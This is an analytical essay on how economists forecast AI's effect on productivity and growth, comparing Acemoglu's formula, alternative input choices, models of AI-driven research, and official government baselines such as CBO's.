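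In a footnote, Acemoglu writes that these exposure estimates are based on anticipated improvements in several AI technologies, including computer vision and software built on language models. The forecast therefore covers more than the chatbots of 2023, since the index counts tasks that need software nobody had yet built. But Acemoglu describes the improvements as "building on current LLM and computer vision technologies", so the index covers new products built around existing models but not better models, the same limit as in the E2 label. Acemoglu also set aside the broadest of the three exposure measures, ζ, as too speculative for the near future.

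The footnote also applies only to the first input. The formula still applies the next two inputs to any task that becomes exposed through a future product, and those inputs allow for almost no progress.

### The profitable share: 23%, from computer vision

A task can be exposed without being worth automating. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) estimated how often automating work with computer vision, software that interprets images, would be worth the cost. They identified 420 tasks in the US economy that consist of looking at something, such as checking products for defects. They asked people familiar with the work how accurate a system would have to be, and calculated what it would cost to build and run.

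Svanberg and colleagues give the example of a small bakery whose five bakers spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients by eye. Automating the checks would save $14,000 a year in wages. In the researchers' main cost estimate, engineering alone would cost $1.765 million at the start and about $243,000 a year afterward, so the bakers keep doing the checks. The researchers found that automation would save money on tasks accounting for 23% of the wages that US businesses outside farming spend on vision work.

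They describe this result as holding "at today's costs". The wages in the calculation are from 2022, the cloud computing price is from April 2023, and the image model that each firm adapts is the size of one published in 2014. Acemoglu, however, presents the 23% as the share of tasks that firms can profitably automate within ten years. His forecast for the early 2030s therefore holds costs fixed at roughly their 2023 level.

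In all of Svanberg and colleagues' simulations of later years, the share of vision work worth automating rises. If the cost of a system falls by 50% a year, the share reaches half by 2026. If it falls by 10% a year, the share is still below half in 2042. Acemoglu tried a version in which the 23% rises to 30%, which increases the TFP gain to about 0.9%. He called the 10% yearly cost decline behind it "quite aggressive", though it is the slowest of the three rates that Svanberg and colleagues simulated. He argues that cheaper chips do not make programmers or data cheaper. Svanberg and colleagues largely agree, as they expect the costs that fall most slowly to determine the overall pace.

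The answer depends even more on how many firms share the cost of a system. The 23% assumes that each firm builds its own. If every firm in the country shared one system for a given task, automating 88% of vision work would already be cost-effective. Several of the same researchers later built a more detailed model in which AI can also do part of a task. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) put the share at 10.8% if each firm builds its own system, 96.7% if firms in the same industry group share one, and 99.6% if the whole economy does. They consider sharing within an industry realistic in the near term.

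Replacing the 23% in Acemoglu's formula with 10.8% gives a productivity gain of 0.3%, and replacing it with 88% gives 2.5%. The 88% figure is probably closer to the truth for chatbots, because their developers sell one model to customers in every industry.

There are reasons to stop short of 88%. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* argues that vision and language are comparable because both need costly customizing for each use, such as teaching a chatbot a company's product range. Svanberg and colleagues add that vendors must win over firms one at a time, and that many firms will refuse to share the data a common system needs. They also concede that language models carry over across settings much better than vision models do, and that text for training them is cheaper to collect. When they published, nobody had measured how many language tasks need no customizing.

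Acemoglu acknowledges that applying the 23% to all of AI is "not an innocuous step", and explains that no comparable estimate existed for other kinds of AI. The 23% also partly reflects a limit on AI capability, because a more capable model needs less customizing and so costs less to use.

### The cost saving and the argument about hard tasks

The 27% is the average of two results from 2023. In an experiment by Noy and Zhang, office workers with access to ChatGPT-3.5 finished short writing tasks, such as press releases, 40% faster. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that a company's customer service staff resolved requests about 14% faster with an AI assistant.

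Acemoglu left a third study out of the main calculation. In it, Peng and colleagues found that programmers using GitHub's Copilot, an early coding assistant, built a simple web server 55.8% faster. Acemoglu objected that the task was unusually narrow and that Copilot had extensive training on it. Including the study raises the TFP gain to 0.89%.

All three studies measured how much early assistants helped people who remained in charge of the task. In the customer service study, the best fifth of the staff did not become faster. One explanation is that the assistant offered roughly what a good employee already knows. If so, a better assistant would help the best employees too. Applying the 27% to the next ten years holds another input fixed, because it assumes that AI will save no more on a task in that time than it did in 2023.

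Acemoglu supports the 27% figure by comparing AI with industrial robots, which save about 30% of labor costs according to expert reports. But software, unlike a robot, can do the same task for many customers at little extra cost. Svanberg and colleagues priced the computing for a vision system at 34 cents an hour. If such a system does the whole task and its developer can spread the engineering costs over many customers, it could save far more than 30% of wages.

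Acemoglu's stronger argument is that future savings will be smaller than those in the studies, because researchers have so far tested AI on tasks that are easy to learn. Acemoglu defines these as tasks with a clear measure of success and a simple connection between actions and results, such as boiling an egg or writing a standard piece of code. Diagnosing a persistent cough is hard to learn because the cause may depend on many things in the patient's past, and there is no large, reliable record of which diagnoses were right. An AI model therefore has to learn from what doctors usually do, and Acemoglu expects it to end up about as good as the average doctor.

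To put a number on this, Acemoglu sorted the 4,089 exposed tasks with a statistical model trained on 500 examples that a research assistant had classified by hand. Weighted by wages, about 73% of them came out as easy. Acemoglu assumed that AI would save 7% of labor costs on the hard ones, half the saving in the customer service study. After multiplying by labor's share of costs, the savings are 14.4% for easy tasks and 3.7% for hard ones:

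(0.033 × 0.144) + (0.013 × 0.037) = 0.0053, or 0.53%

Here 3.3% is the share of GDP in easy tasks that AI affects, and 1.3% is the share in hard ones.

This is a real reason to think that a snapshot could overstate later gains, but it assumes that AI must learn hard tasks by imitating people. Acemoglu mentions an exception. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, had to solve a problem with no simple connection between action and result. But scientists could check the shapes, and with enough computing power the system did better than people. How much AI will save on hard tasks therefore depends on how many of them have results that somebody can check. Acemoglu acknowledges that the 7% is a guess, since AI had barely affected such tasks. The argument lowers the forecast only from 0.66% to 0.53%, so the gain would be small even without it.

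Another omission has the opposite effect. Acemoglu disregards improvements to tasks that machines already do, because AI affects different tasks from those that robots and older software took over. But AI will take over some tasks early in the ten-year period, and later models may do them better or more cheaply. In the formula, this progress would appear as a cost saving that rises each year.

The last input, labor's share of costs, comes from US national accounts for 2018 to 2022. It does not measure AI and includes no limit on AI capability, although it would fall if AI replaced a large part of the workforce.

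Acemoglu regards 0.66% as an upper bound, mainly because of slow adoption. Fewer than 1.5% of US businesses had invested in AI in 2019, and research on earlier digital technology suggests that firms may need twenty years to reorganize around it. These delays could outweigh everything the snapshots miss. But an upper bound needs a high estimate for every input, and this one uses estimates of the profitable share and the cost saving from around 2023.

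The paper's assumed limit on AI capability is easy to miss. In one sentence, Acemoglu describes the gain as relative to a world without the "current suite" of AI advances, so a careful reader can tell which AI the figure covers. The paper's opening summary leaves out that condition and presents the figure as AI's effect over the next ten years.

### The same formula with a tenfold gain

A few months after Acemoglu first circulated the paper, Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put their own reading of the evidence into the formula:

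0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068, or 6.8%

This is a gain of 0.68 percentage points a year for ten years, about ten times Acemoglu's. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets the two calculations side by side and lets visitors try their own values. The table below starts from Acemoglu's inputs and replaces one at a time with Aghion and Bunel's.

| Input changed | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | TFP gain over ten years |
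| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | 0.66% |
| Exposed share | 20% | 60% | 2.0% |
| Profitable share | 23% | 50% | 1.4% |
| Saving in labor costs | 27% | 40% | 1.0% |
| Labor's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 0.7% |
| All four | – | – | 6.8% |

No single change brings the gain close to 6.8%. The difference is tenfold because the formula multiplies its inputs, and 3.0 × 2.2 × 1.5 × 1.07 is a little over 10.

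Most of the gap comes from how Aghion and Bunel measure exposure and cost savings, not from an expectation of much more capable AI. Their 60% for exposure comes from the IMF's ability-based score, which defines exposure more broadly but doesn't assume better AI. Their 40% for the cost saving includes the Copilot study. It also uses the customer service results after users had practiced for three months with the same early AI, by which time the gain had grown from 14% to about 25%.

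Of Aghion and Bunel's changes to the inputs, only raising the profitable share from 23% to 50% allows for progress. They object that keeping the share at 23% amounts to assuming no cost-saving advances for a decade, and that generative AI might differ from computer vision anyway. To correct the first problem, they take an estimate that computing gets 22% cheaper each year and use simulations by Svanberg and colleagues to find the share after ten years. This change roughly doubles the gain. It may be too generous for computer vision, because it assumes the whole cost of a system falls as fast as the cost of computing. The other changes, which together multiply the gain by almost five, reflect disagreement about the AI of 2023.

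Aghion and Bunel also calculated a range using the lowest and then the highest values they found plausible for each input. It runs from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, and they see it chiefly as a sign of how uncertain the effect is. They say their figure may be too low because it leaves out AI's effect on research. They don't say that it may also be too low because they hold the exposed share and the cost saving at the level of early AI for the whole decade.

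### What happens when AI can help with everything

A more extreme test is to set both shares to 100% and keep Acemoglu's other two inputs:

1.00 × 1.00 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.144, or about 14%

In this economy AI is profitable on every task, including the work of surgeons, roofers and judges. Yet after ten years productivity is only 14% higher, a gain of about 1.4% a year. Correcting for the small-change problem raises the total gain only to about 17%, the increase in output that a 14.4% fall in costs allows. The gain stays low because AI saves surgeons and roofers exactly as much as it saved the people in the 2023 studies, who were writing press releases and answering customers.

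In the reverse test, AI saves 90% of labor costs but firms can still use it on only 4.6% of the economy, and the gain is again small, at 2.2%. Lifting only one ceiling leaves the forecast modest because the others remain in place, so each ceiling looks harmless when tested alone. If both shares were 100% and the saving were 90%, total costs would fall by 48%, and the same workers and machines could produce nearly twice as much.

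That last result shows that the low figures come from the inputs and that the formula allows large ones. It is not reliable as a forecast, because it is far outside the range of small changes for which Hulten's theorem holds, and one important task that AI could not do would lower it considerably. The MIT Stone Center has since added a third set of inputs, by Korinek and colleagues (2026), who raise the first three of the four inputs together and get gains of 0.7% to 13.4% over six years.

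### How the OECD and the IMF use the formula

The OECD has adapted Acemoglu's method several times. The first version, *Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024), combines measured gains on individual tasks, the exposure of different activities to AI, and the rate at which firms are likely to adopt it. It replaces Acemoglu's profitable share, which is based on the cost of vision systems, with an adoption rate based on how fast technology spreads. It forecasts that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points to annual TFP growth over ten years. Even the lower end of that range is more than three times Acemoglu's figure.

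Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) then extended the method to the G7, working sector by sector with slow, medium and fast adoption over ten years. According to *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, AI would add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth in the countries whose industries are most exposed. *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity* (2025) gives a range of 0.3 to 0.7 points of TFP for the United States and says that other G7 countries may gain up to 50% less, because their industries differ and they may adopt AI more slowly.

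These gains are substantial by recent standards. Labor productivity in the G7 grew by an average of only 0.6% a year from 2014 to 2023, according to the OECD's 2026 report on growth, as quoted in Conversable Economist's *AI and Future Growth* (2026). An extra 1.3 points would triple that rate.

Unlike Acemoglu, the OECD's economists make AI capability a visible part of their scenarios. The most optimistic scenario in the 2026 report combines "expanded AI capabilities" with adoption as fast as that of mobile phones. In slides from the OECD's *KI Forum*, however, the medium-adoption scenario also has expanded capabilities. The difference between medium and fast adoption therefore shows only the effect of faster adoption, and neither scenario shows what would happen if AI improved beyond the expanded level. That level is a top-scenario limit, and it is partly stated because the label shows that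 the economists chose a level of capability. The gains on individual tasks come from existing studies, so the cost saving is a snapshot here as well, but the label doesn't indicate this.

Of the forecasts that reuse the formula, the IMF economists' five-year forecast for Europe has the most clearly stated limit, which affects how others can use the result. For example, a finance ministry planning for 2045 cannot repeat the five-year gain four times, because that would use measurements from the first years of chatbots to describe AI two decades later.

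## Gains that stop: one-time productivity boosts and the omission of research

The productivity formula gives a total gain, so a longer forecast must also assume how fast the economy grows after firms have made that gain. Forecasters usually assume that growth returns to its old rate. This limits AI's effect however high the inputs are, because no share or saving can exceed 100%. Even if AI did all the work in the economy for free, output would roughly double once and then grow as before. For growth to stay higher, something has to keep improving. The main candidate is research, which Acemoglu leaves out, as do Aghion and Bunel.

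### A single wave of adoption

Arnon's forecast for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a University of Pennsylvania group that analyzes US fiscal policy, runs to 2075, so it covers several decades after most firms have adopted AI. Arnon projects that AI will make GDP 1.5% higher in 2035, just under 3% higher in 2055 and 3.7% higher in 2075.

Arnon starts from Acemoglu's formula but puts the exposed share at 40%, twice Acemoglu's figure. Both economists use labels from Eloundou and colleagues. According to Arnon, Acemoglu took a score of 0.5 to mean that AI could do exactly half of a task, when it meant 50 to 90%, and therefore excluded those tasks. Arnon keeps Acemoglu's estimate that using AI is profitable for 23% of the exposed share at the start, so AI initially affects just under 10% of GDP. This rises to about 15% over two decades as exposed industries grow faster than the rest and AI becomes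 worth using on more tasks.

Arnon multiplies the long-run gain by an adoption rate that rises over time. He estimates that rate by combining the histories of the personal computer, the internet, cloud computing and the smartphone, counting each from its first mass-market product. These technologies spread in much the same way at work. Between 40 and 50% of workers used them after ten years, and adoption then slowed sharply. Generative AI started somewhat faster, with 26% of workers using it on the job in the second half of 2024, two years after the release of ChatGPT. Arnon extends the combined curve to 35 years after launch and assumes that firms will have almost fully adopted generative AI within about fifteen years.

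In the forecast, AI's effect on yearly growth rises and falls with new adoption. It is 0.01 percentage points in 2025, 0.18 in 2030, about 0.2 at its peak in 2032 and 0.1 by the end of the 2030s, and it eventually settles just below 0.04. This remaining effect comes from a shift between industries rather than from further progress in AI. The industries that benefit most from AI, such as software, already had faster productivity growth, and they become a larger part of the economy. Between 2055 and 2075 the total gain rises by about 0.7 points, or 0.035 a year, which is roughly what this shift would produce by itself, so an AI system released in 2060 has almost no effect on the forecast.

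Unlike Acemoglu, Arnon assumes that AI will improve. He starts with a 25% saving in labor costs, the average of several studies with results from about 10% to 55%, and assumes it will rise to 40% over the coming decades. With Acemoglu's labor share of 0.535, the early inputs (10% of GDP and a 25% saving) give a long-run gain of about 1.3%, and the later ones (15% and 40%) give 3.2%. If the share of GDP rose to 15% but the saving stayed at 25%, the gain would be 2.0%, so better AI accounts for more than a third of the 3.2%.

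A limit of 40% is still low for 2075, even as an average over all affected tasks, because Noy and Zhang had already measured a 40% gain in speed on writing tasks in 2023. Doubling the limit to 80% would double the long-run gain, though growth would return to its old rate once the saving stopped rising. By comparison, also counting tasks that AI can do less than half of raises the 2075 gain only from 3.7% to 4.4%.

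Arnon says that the forecast covers only generative AI and leaves out changes in product quality, new products and kinds of work, and any effect on innovation, which he thinks could raise or lower productivity growth. He also warns that developments in AI could change the estimates significantly. He states the ceiling, but mentions the omission of innovation only in a section on limitations and not in the opening summary, which gives the permanent effect as less than 0.04 points.

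Such a forecast is easy to misread. In Penn Wharton's estimate, most of the boost to growth is temporary, while the higher level of output persists. Yet Third Way's *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget*, a memo from a US think tank, describes the estimate as "a small but persistent boost to productivity growth".

The four technologies behind Arnon's adoption curve all reached the mass market between 1981 and 2007, yet the forecast includes only one new wave in fifty years. A good defense is that the old growth rate already includes the effects of successive technologies, so adding every future wave on top would count some of them twice. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) make the related point that generative AI can raise productivity growth only if it contributes more than the fading gains from earlier information technology, which are part of the trend. On this view, later AI systems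 are among the innovations that keep the trend from falling. The return to trend is reasonable if those systems turn out about as useful as the personal computer and the internet, but it amounts to a tight capability ceiling if they are much more useful.

### The same gain with faster innovation added

In *Machines of mind*, Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2023) separate two effects of AI. In the first, AI makes people better at producing what the economy already produces. If cognitive workers become 30% more productive and cognitive work makes up 60% of the economy, output rises by 0.30 × 0.60 = 18%. They spread this one-time gain over ten years. The 18% is twelve times Arnon's figure for 2035, largely because they apply the gain to all cognitive work, while Arnon counts only the tenth of the economy that is exposed to AI and where using it is profitable.

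The second effect is on innovation. Cognitive workers also invent products and work out how to introduce them, so making these workers more productive should speed up later growth too. Baily and his coauthors illustrate this with an extra percentage point of growth a year. The table starts with output at 100 and baseline growth of 1.5% a year, and extends their assumptions to forty years.

| Year | No AI effect | One-time gain of 18% | One-time gain plus 1 point a year |
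| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 116 | 137 | 151 |
| 20 | 135 | 159 | 193 |
| 40 | 181 | 214 | 317 |

In year 20, the baseline economy is 100 × 1.015²⁰ = 135, compared with 135 × 1.18 = 159 with the one-time gain alone and 100 × 1.025²⁰ × 1.18 = 193 with faster innovation as well. The one-time gain alone keeps the economy 18% ahead of the baseline forever. Adding faster innovation puts it 30% ahead after ten years, 44% after twenty and 75% after forty. A forecast that leaves out the faster innovation therefore misses more of the gain the further ahead it runs.

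The extra point of growth has weaker support than the 18%. In Baily and colleagues' example, a 20% rise in innovators' productivity increases growth by 20%, from 2% to 2.4%. By the same rule, the 30% they assume for cognitive workers would raise growth from 1.5% to 1.95%, less than half a point. Innovators would have to become 67% more productive to add a full point. With the smaller increase, output in year 20 is 174 instead of 193, still well above 159.

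Even this optimistic forecast may describe only the effects of early AI. In slides from September, Korinek (2023) listed a higher level of productivity and faster innovation as the effects of "only the current generation of models", and added that the next generation would be more powerful. *Machines of mind* also predicts more dramatic advances in AI. It notes that growth would keep accelerating if AI helped to improve AI, but the extra growth in its illustration stays at one percentage point.

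### The BIS model: a decade of faster growth

Economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, also assumed a gain that stops. In *The impact of artificial intelligence on output and inflation*, Aldasoro, Doerr and colleagues (2024) divided a rise in productivity among industries according to each one's exposure to AI. As Cunningham quotes them, they assumed that AI raises yearly productivity growth by 1.5 percentage points for a decade, and found that GDP would then be almost 30% higher than without AI.

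The BIS economists took the 1.5 points as an input from earlier estimates, including Goldman Sachs' forecast, so the figure doesn't independently support that forecast. Only the 30% GDP gain is a result of their model. Ten years of 1.5 extra points raise productivity by about 16%, and the rest of the gain comes from responses such as more investment and cheaper inputs from other industries. Cunningham's list of forecasts puts the BIS at 2.5 points a year, which seems to be the GDP gain converted to a yearly rate. The same model can therefore appear in comparisons as either 1.5 or 2.5 points.

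Aldasoro and colleagues at the BIS assume that AI's direct boost to productivity growth ends after year ten and that productivity stays at the higher level. This is a sensible simplification for studying how a productivity boost affects inflation. They found that inflation falls at first if households and firms don't foresee the gains, and rises immediately if they do.

The simplification matters more when a paper uses the model to illustrate what AI will do to the economy in general. BIS's *Artificial intelligence and the economy*, a chapter of its 2024 annual report, does this shortly after explaining that AI can spur innovation and so raise future growth. *Artificial intelligence, labour markets and inflation*, a policy brief by Aldasoro, Doerr and colleagues based on that chapter, calls this effect on innovation "the hallmark" of a general-purpose technology, but the model has no separate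 term for it.

By 2026, BIS economists put the median estimate across studies at about 0.5 percentage points of TFP growth a year, a third of the rate in the earlier model. They said both the size of the effect and how long it will last were uncertain.

### What research adds to the calculation

Economists represent research with an *idea production function*, which relates the growth of technology to the effort that goes into research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses a standard version, which can be written as:

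growth rate of technology = δ × R^λ ÷ A^β

R is research effort, A is the level of technology, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and is lower when research teams duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is above zero, the same research effort produces slower growth as technology advances.

There is good evidence that β is above zero. Bloom and colleagues, whom Tadepalli cites, found in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the US economy as a whole, they estimated that research effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth constant. Tadepalli's examples from AI are removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of data. Developers have already made both improvements and can't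 make them again.

Under this equation, a one-time boost to research productivity from AI raises growth only temporarily. Suppose that λ is 1, β is 3 and technology grows by 1.5% a year. If AI suddenly makes all research 20% more productive, growth jumps to 1.8%. But faster progress makes new ideas harder to find sooner, so growth gradually falls back to 1.5%. Technology is 2.4% more advanced than it would have been after ten years, 3.8% after twenty and about 6% in the long run.

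So AI that stays at one level of ability produces a one-time gain in research too, though the gain is fairly large and arrives slowly. Baily and colleagues wrote that more efficient cognitive workers would raise growth "in perpetuity", which doesn't follow if ideas keep getting harder to find. In this example, research effort would have to grow by 7.5% a year instead of 4.5% to keep growth at 2.5% instead of 1.5%. AI would have to supply the extra three percentage points every year, either by becoming better at research or by doing more of it. A lasting increase in growth therefore depends on continued progress in AI, which a capability ceiling rules out.

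### When AI research speeds itself up

AI itself could sustain progress. If AI does research and research improves AI, then R rises with A. Continued progress then depends on whether R rises fast enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model two feedback loops. In the technological loop, discoveries in one field make research in others more productive. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. If the two loops together outweigh the diminishing returns to research, growth becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising.

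They also ran a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI progress. If AI does all software research and automates 5% of the work in other sectors, the economy reaches a singularity within six years, meaning that the equations give infinite values. A real economy would run into some limit first, so the six-year figure is not a reliable date. Still, AI adds less than 1% to output over the first six years of Arnon's forecast. Most of the difference comes from letting AI automate research and feed the results back into further research.

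Whether such a loop would sustain itself is an open question. Tadepalli models AI research alone, with fixed computing power and a fixed number of human researchers. In this model, AI has to improve in two ways to sustain the loop. It has to become able to do more of the tasks in AI research, because otherwise the tasks left to humans limit overall progress. It also has to do more research with each unit of computing power, because otherwise the fixed supply is spread more thinly as more tasks are automated.

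For progress to keep accelerating, each doubling of cumulative research effort has to bring more than one doubling of both capability and efficiency. Tadepalli estimates 3.45 doublings for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, but both estimates have wide ranges that extend well below 1. The loop sustains itself in 49% of his simulations. That result depends most on the rate of efficiency progress, for which published estimates differ by a factor of ten. The loop never sustains itself in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it does in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

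These odds concern progress in AI, not national output, which also depends on adoption and physical bottlenecks. But they don't justify leaving research out, because even if the loop fades, AI would speed up research for a while and produce a one-time gain like the 6% in the example above.

### Are there good reasons to leave research out?

Forecasts in which the gain stops have some historical support. Baily and colleagues recall that investment in computers and communications produced a surge in US productivity growth that began in the 1990s and lasted about ten years. Growth then slowed, even though researchers were using those computers too. This precedent is a good guide to AI that remains a tool for human researchers, but a poor one to AI that does the research itself, because computers did not add to the number of researchers.

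Another reason to leave out AI's effect on research is a short horizon, such as the five years of the IMF economists' European forecast. Discoveries take time to become products, so even a large effect on research might add little to output within five years. This argument is weaker over ten years, and it does not apply to a forecast that runs to 2075. In the example above, technology is 2.4% higher after ten years, which is more than the total gain in Arnon's forecast for 2035, although the example assumes that AI helps all researchers from the first day and that firms use the results at once.

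Arnon says he left the effect out because data are lacking, and he promises to update the projections as more arrive. That was fair in September 2025, but leaving the effect out is the same as estimating it at zero, which is a low guess unless AI is about as likely to harm innovation as to help it. Forecasters also have better methods now. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) shows that AI's effect on a field of research depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. A forecaster could publish scenarios with low and high values for these factors, much as Aghion and Bunel did for the inputs to the productivity formula.

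Adding research to Arnon's forecast may make little difference if his other inputs stay the same. He rates 31% of scientists' tasks as exposed, less than the 40% he finds for labor income as a whole. If AI cut the cost of research only as much as it cuts costs in the rest of the economy in his forecast, about 3% in the long run, technology would end up only about 1% higher with the exponents used above. Research would matter much more if AI could do most of a scientist's work, but Arnon's other inputs rule that out.

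The most serious objection is that research has bottlenecks of its own. An AI system that reads every paper on cancer still has to wait for the results of clinical trials. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds that more researchers help only to the extent that they can divide the work usefully and combine the results. Standard growth models omit this limit because they assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. Tadepalli's model also omits possible shortages of computing power for training models and running experiments.

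These are reasons to expect a smaller or later effect, but not zero effect. The Epoch AI article still concludes that automating research would probably produce a technological explosion, and Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over research tasks fast enough.

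## Government baselines, official scenarios and the policies planned on them

To project tax revenue, pensions and debt, government economists need a forecast of the whole economy, called a *baseline*. Acemoglu and Arnon forecast only the effect of AI, whereas a baseline has to cover everything from birth rates to tariffs. AI may be one small number in it or not be quantified at all.

### How officials make a baseline

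The nonpartisan Congressional Budget Office (CBO) prepares the projections that the US Congress uses for its budgets. CBO assumes that current laws stay in place and aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes (CBO, 2026). According to the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *February 2026 CBO Baseline Webinar* (2026), CBO uses a model of the short-run economy for the first five years and estimates of the economy's capacity for the next five.

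Capacity here means *potential GDP*, the most that the economy can sustainably produce. Its growth has two parts:

growth in potential GDP ≈ growth in the potential labor force + growth in output per worker

Output per worker depends on capital per worker and total factor productivity, which CBO (2025) estimates for nonfarm businesses. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects that potential GDP will grow by 2.1% a year from 2026 to 2030 and by 1.8% a year from 2031 to 2036.

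AI could change any of these inputs. Better software could raise TFP, and data centers add to capital. The labor force would shrink if workers who lost their jobs to AI stopped looking for new ones. CBO does not appear to expect this on any significant scale. In its slides, labor force participation (the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one) falls from 62.5% in 2025 to 61.9% in 2036, which CBO attributes to the changing makeup of the population. Unemployment returns in 2032 to 4.2%, the rate CBO considers normal outside booms and recessions.

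### CBO's tenth of a point

CBO made its first explicit productivity adjustment for AI in February 2026, according to CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. The adjustment is small, adding 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth in the nonfarm business sector over the coming decade, according to Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner's *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that this makes output 1% higher in 2036 than it would be without AI.

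The two numbers are consistent. Dynan and colleagues estimate that an extra 0.5 points a year of TFP growth would raise GDP by about 5% after ten years, so CBO's addition, which is a fifth as large, would raise it by about 1%. CBO's addition is slightly above Acemoglu's upper bound of just under 0.07 points and less than half the lowest OECD estimate for the United States.

CBO (2026) attributes the faster productivity growth to wider adoption of generative AI, which sounds more like existing technology spreading than AI improving. If AI became much better next year, the 0.1 figure ought to change, and CBO's economists would have to change it themselves at the next revision. They usually publish a baseline twice a year, so an outdated ten-year figure need not stay in use for long.

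CBO also projects the budget thirty years ahead, and Dynan and colleagues note that it has not published what it assumes about AI after the first decade. Some of the totals are public. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, give CBO's averages for the late 2020s and the late 2040s:

| CBO's projection | 2025–2029 | Late 2040s |
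| --- | --- | --- |
| TFP growth a year | 0.82% | 1.1% |
| Labor force participation | 62.4% | 62.1% |

Total factor productivity growth rises by about 0.3 percentage points. AI could account for some of the increase, or productivity growth could be returning to an older average, and outsiders can't tell which. Labor force participation hardly changes over twenty years, whereas the economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed expect it to fall to 58.3% by 2050.

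A forecaster who aims for the middle of the range has a reason to keep the AI estimate small. Suppose there are six chances in seven that AI adds 0.1 points a year and one chance in seven that it adds 3 points. The middle outcome is 0.1, but the average is about 0.5. A baseline built on the middle outcome would be right most of the time but would omit the case that matters most for a treasury's plans. This problem comes from using one number for a lopsided risk, and CBO could have it without assuming any limit on AI.

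Philip Luck, who wrote the CSIS analysis, thinks that even a small addition may be premature. US labor productivity grew by about 1.3% a year from 2013 to 2019 and has grown by 2.4% a year since 2022, and optimists credit new technology for the increase. Luck found that none of six measures of AI exposure predicted which industries' productivity accelerated. The industries that cut hours most had kept too many workers during the pandemic. Federal Reserve economists similarly judge in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) that AI's effect on aggregate productivity has been small so far and that the recent pickup probably has older causes.

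This is good evidence against crediting AI with the growth of the past few years. It is much weaker evidence about 2036, because Luck's industry data on productivity end in 2024 and the null result covers only the AI available by then. CSIS also warns that misreading productivity could add $2.2 trillion to federal borrowing over ten years, but most of that has little to do with CBO's AI adjustment. By CBO's rule of thumb, which Luck quotes, 0.1 points of productivity growth is worth about $300 billion over a decade. The $2.2 trillion is the cost if the whole labor-driven part of the recent acceleration reversed.

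### Nine forecasts of US growth

Karger and colleagues compared nine published forecasts of average US growth for 2025–2029. Eight are between 1.9% and 2.1% a year. These come from CBO, Federal Reserve policymakers, the IMF's *World Economic Outlook*, the OECD, the Survey of Professional Forecasters, Goldman Sachs, the Conference Board (a business research group) and the consulting firm Deloitte. The ninth, from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), is 2.8%.

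The eight growth forecasts are close even though some of the institutions behind them disagree widely about AI. Goldman Sachs' economists expect AI to add 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth, about fifteen times CBO's figure, but the bank's growth forecast is within 0.2 points of CBO's. Timing explains at least part of this, because the gain Goldman expects depends on wide adoption and little of it would arrive by 2029.

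A forecast near 2% can also include a gain from AI that other factors offset. CBO lists AI among several offsetting factors, including slow labor supply growth as the population ages, and expects reduced immigration to slow labor supply growth further. Economists at the San Francisco Fed also estimate trend growth at 2%. The bank's *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* leaves open whether the recent productivity gains are a lasting benefit of investment in AI or a temporary boost.

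So the cluster at 2% is weak evidence that the forecasts assume a capability ceiling, since slow adoption alone could justify that figure over five years. The two longer forecasts in the comparison deserve more suspicion. CBO and the OECD expect growth of 1.3% and 1.6% a year in 2045–2049, slower than in this decade, even though AI will have had more than twenty years to improve and spread by then. For growth to slow anyway, AI's contribution has to be smaller than the drag from an aging population. That is plausible if AI adds a tenth of a point to growth, but hard to believe if it can do most jobs.

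The White House's optimistic growth figure does not necessarily assume more capable AI than a pessimistic forecast does. Trump administration officials have talked of 3–4% growth in 2026, as the Reuters reporters Lawder and Cowan note, amid rising investment in factories and AI data centers. Building a data center adds to GDP however capable the models it runs turn out to be. OMB's forecasts also assume that Congress adopts the president's policies, while CBO's assume current law.

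The gap between official growth forecasts matters for the budget. AEI, a conservative think tank, contrasts CBO's forecast of 1.8% a year through 2036 with the administration's 3.0%. After ten years, the economy would be about 12% larger under the administration's forecast than under CBO's.

### The most capable AI in official scenarios

Governments have also published scenarios in which AI advances much further. In 2023 the UK's Government Office for Science wrote five scenarios for 2030. In one, AI falls short of expectations. In the most advanced, a large laboratory launches a system it calls artificial general intelligence, the evidence seems to support the claim, and growth starts to pick up. The office gave no probabilities and described the economic effects in words.

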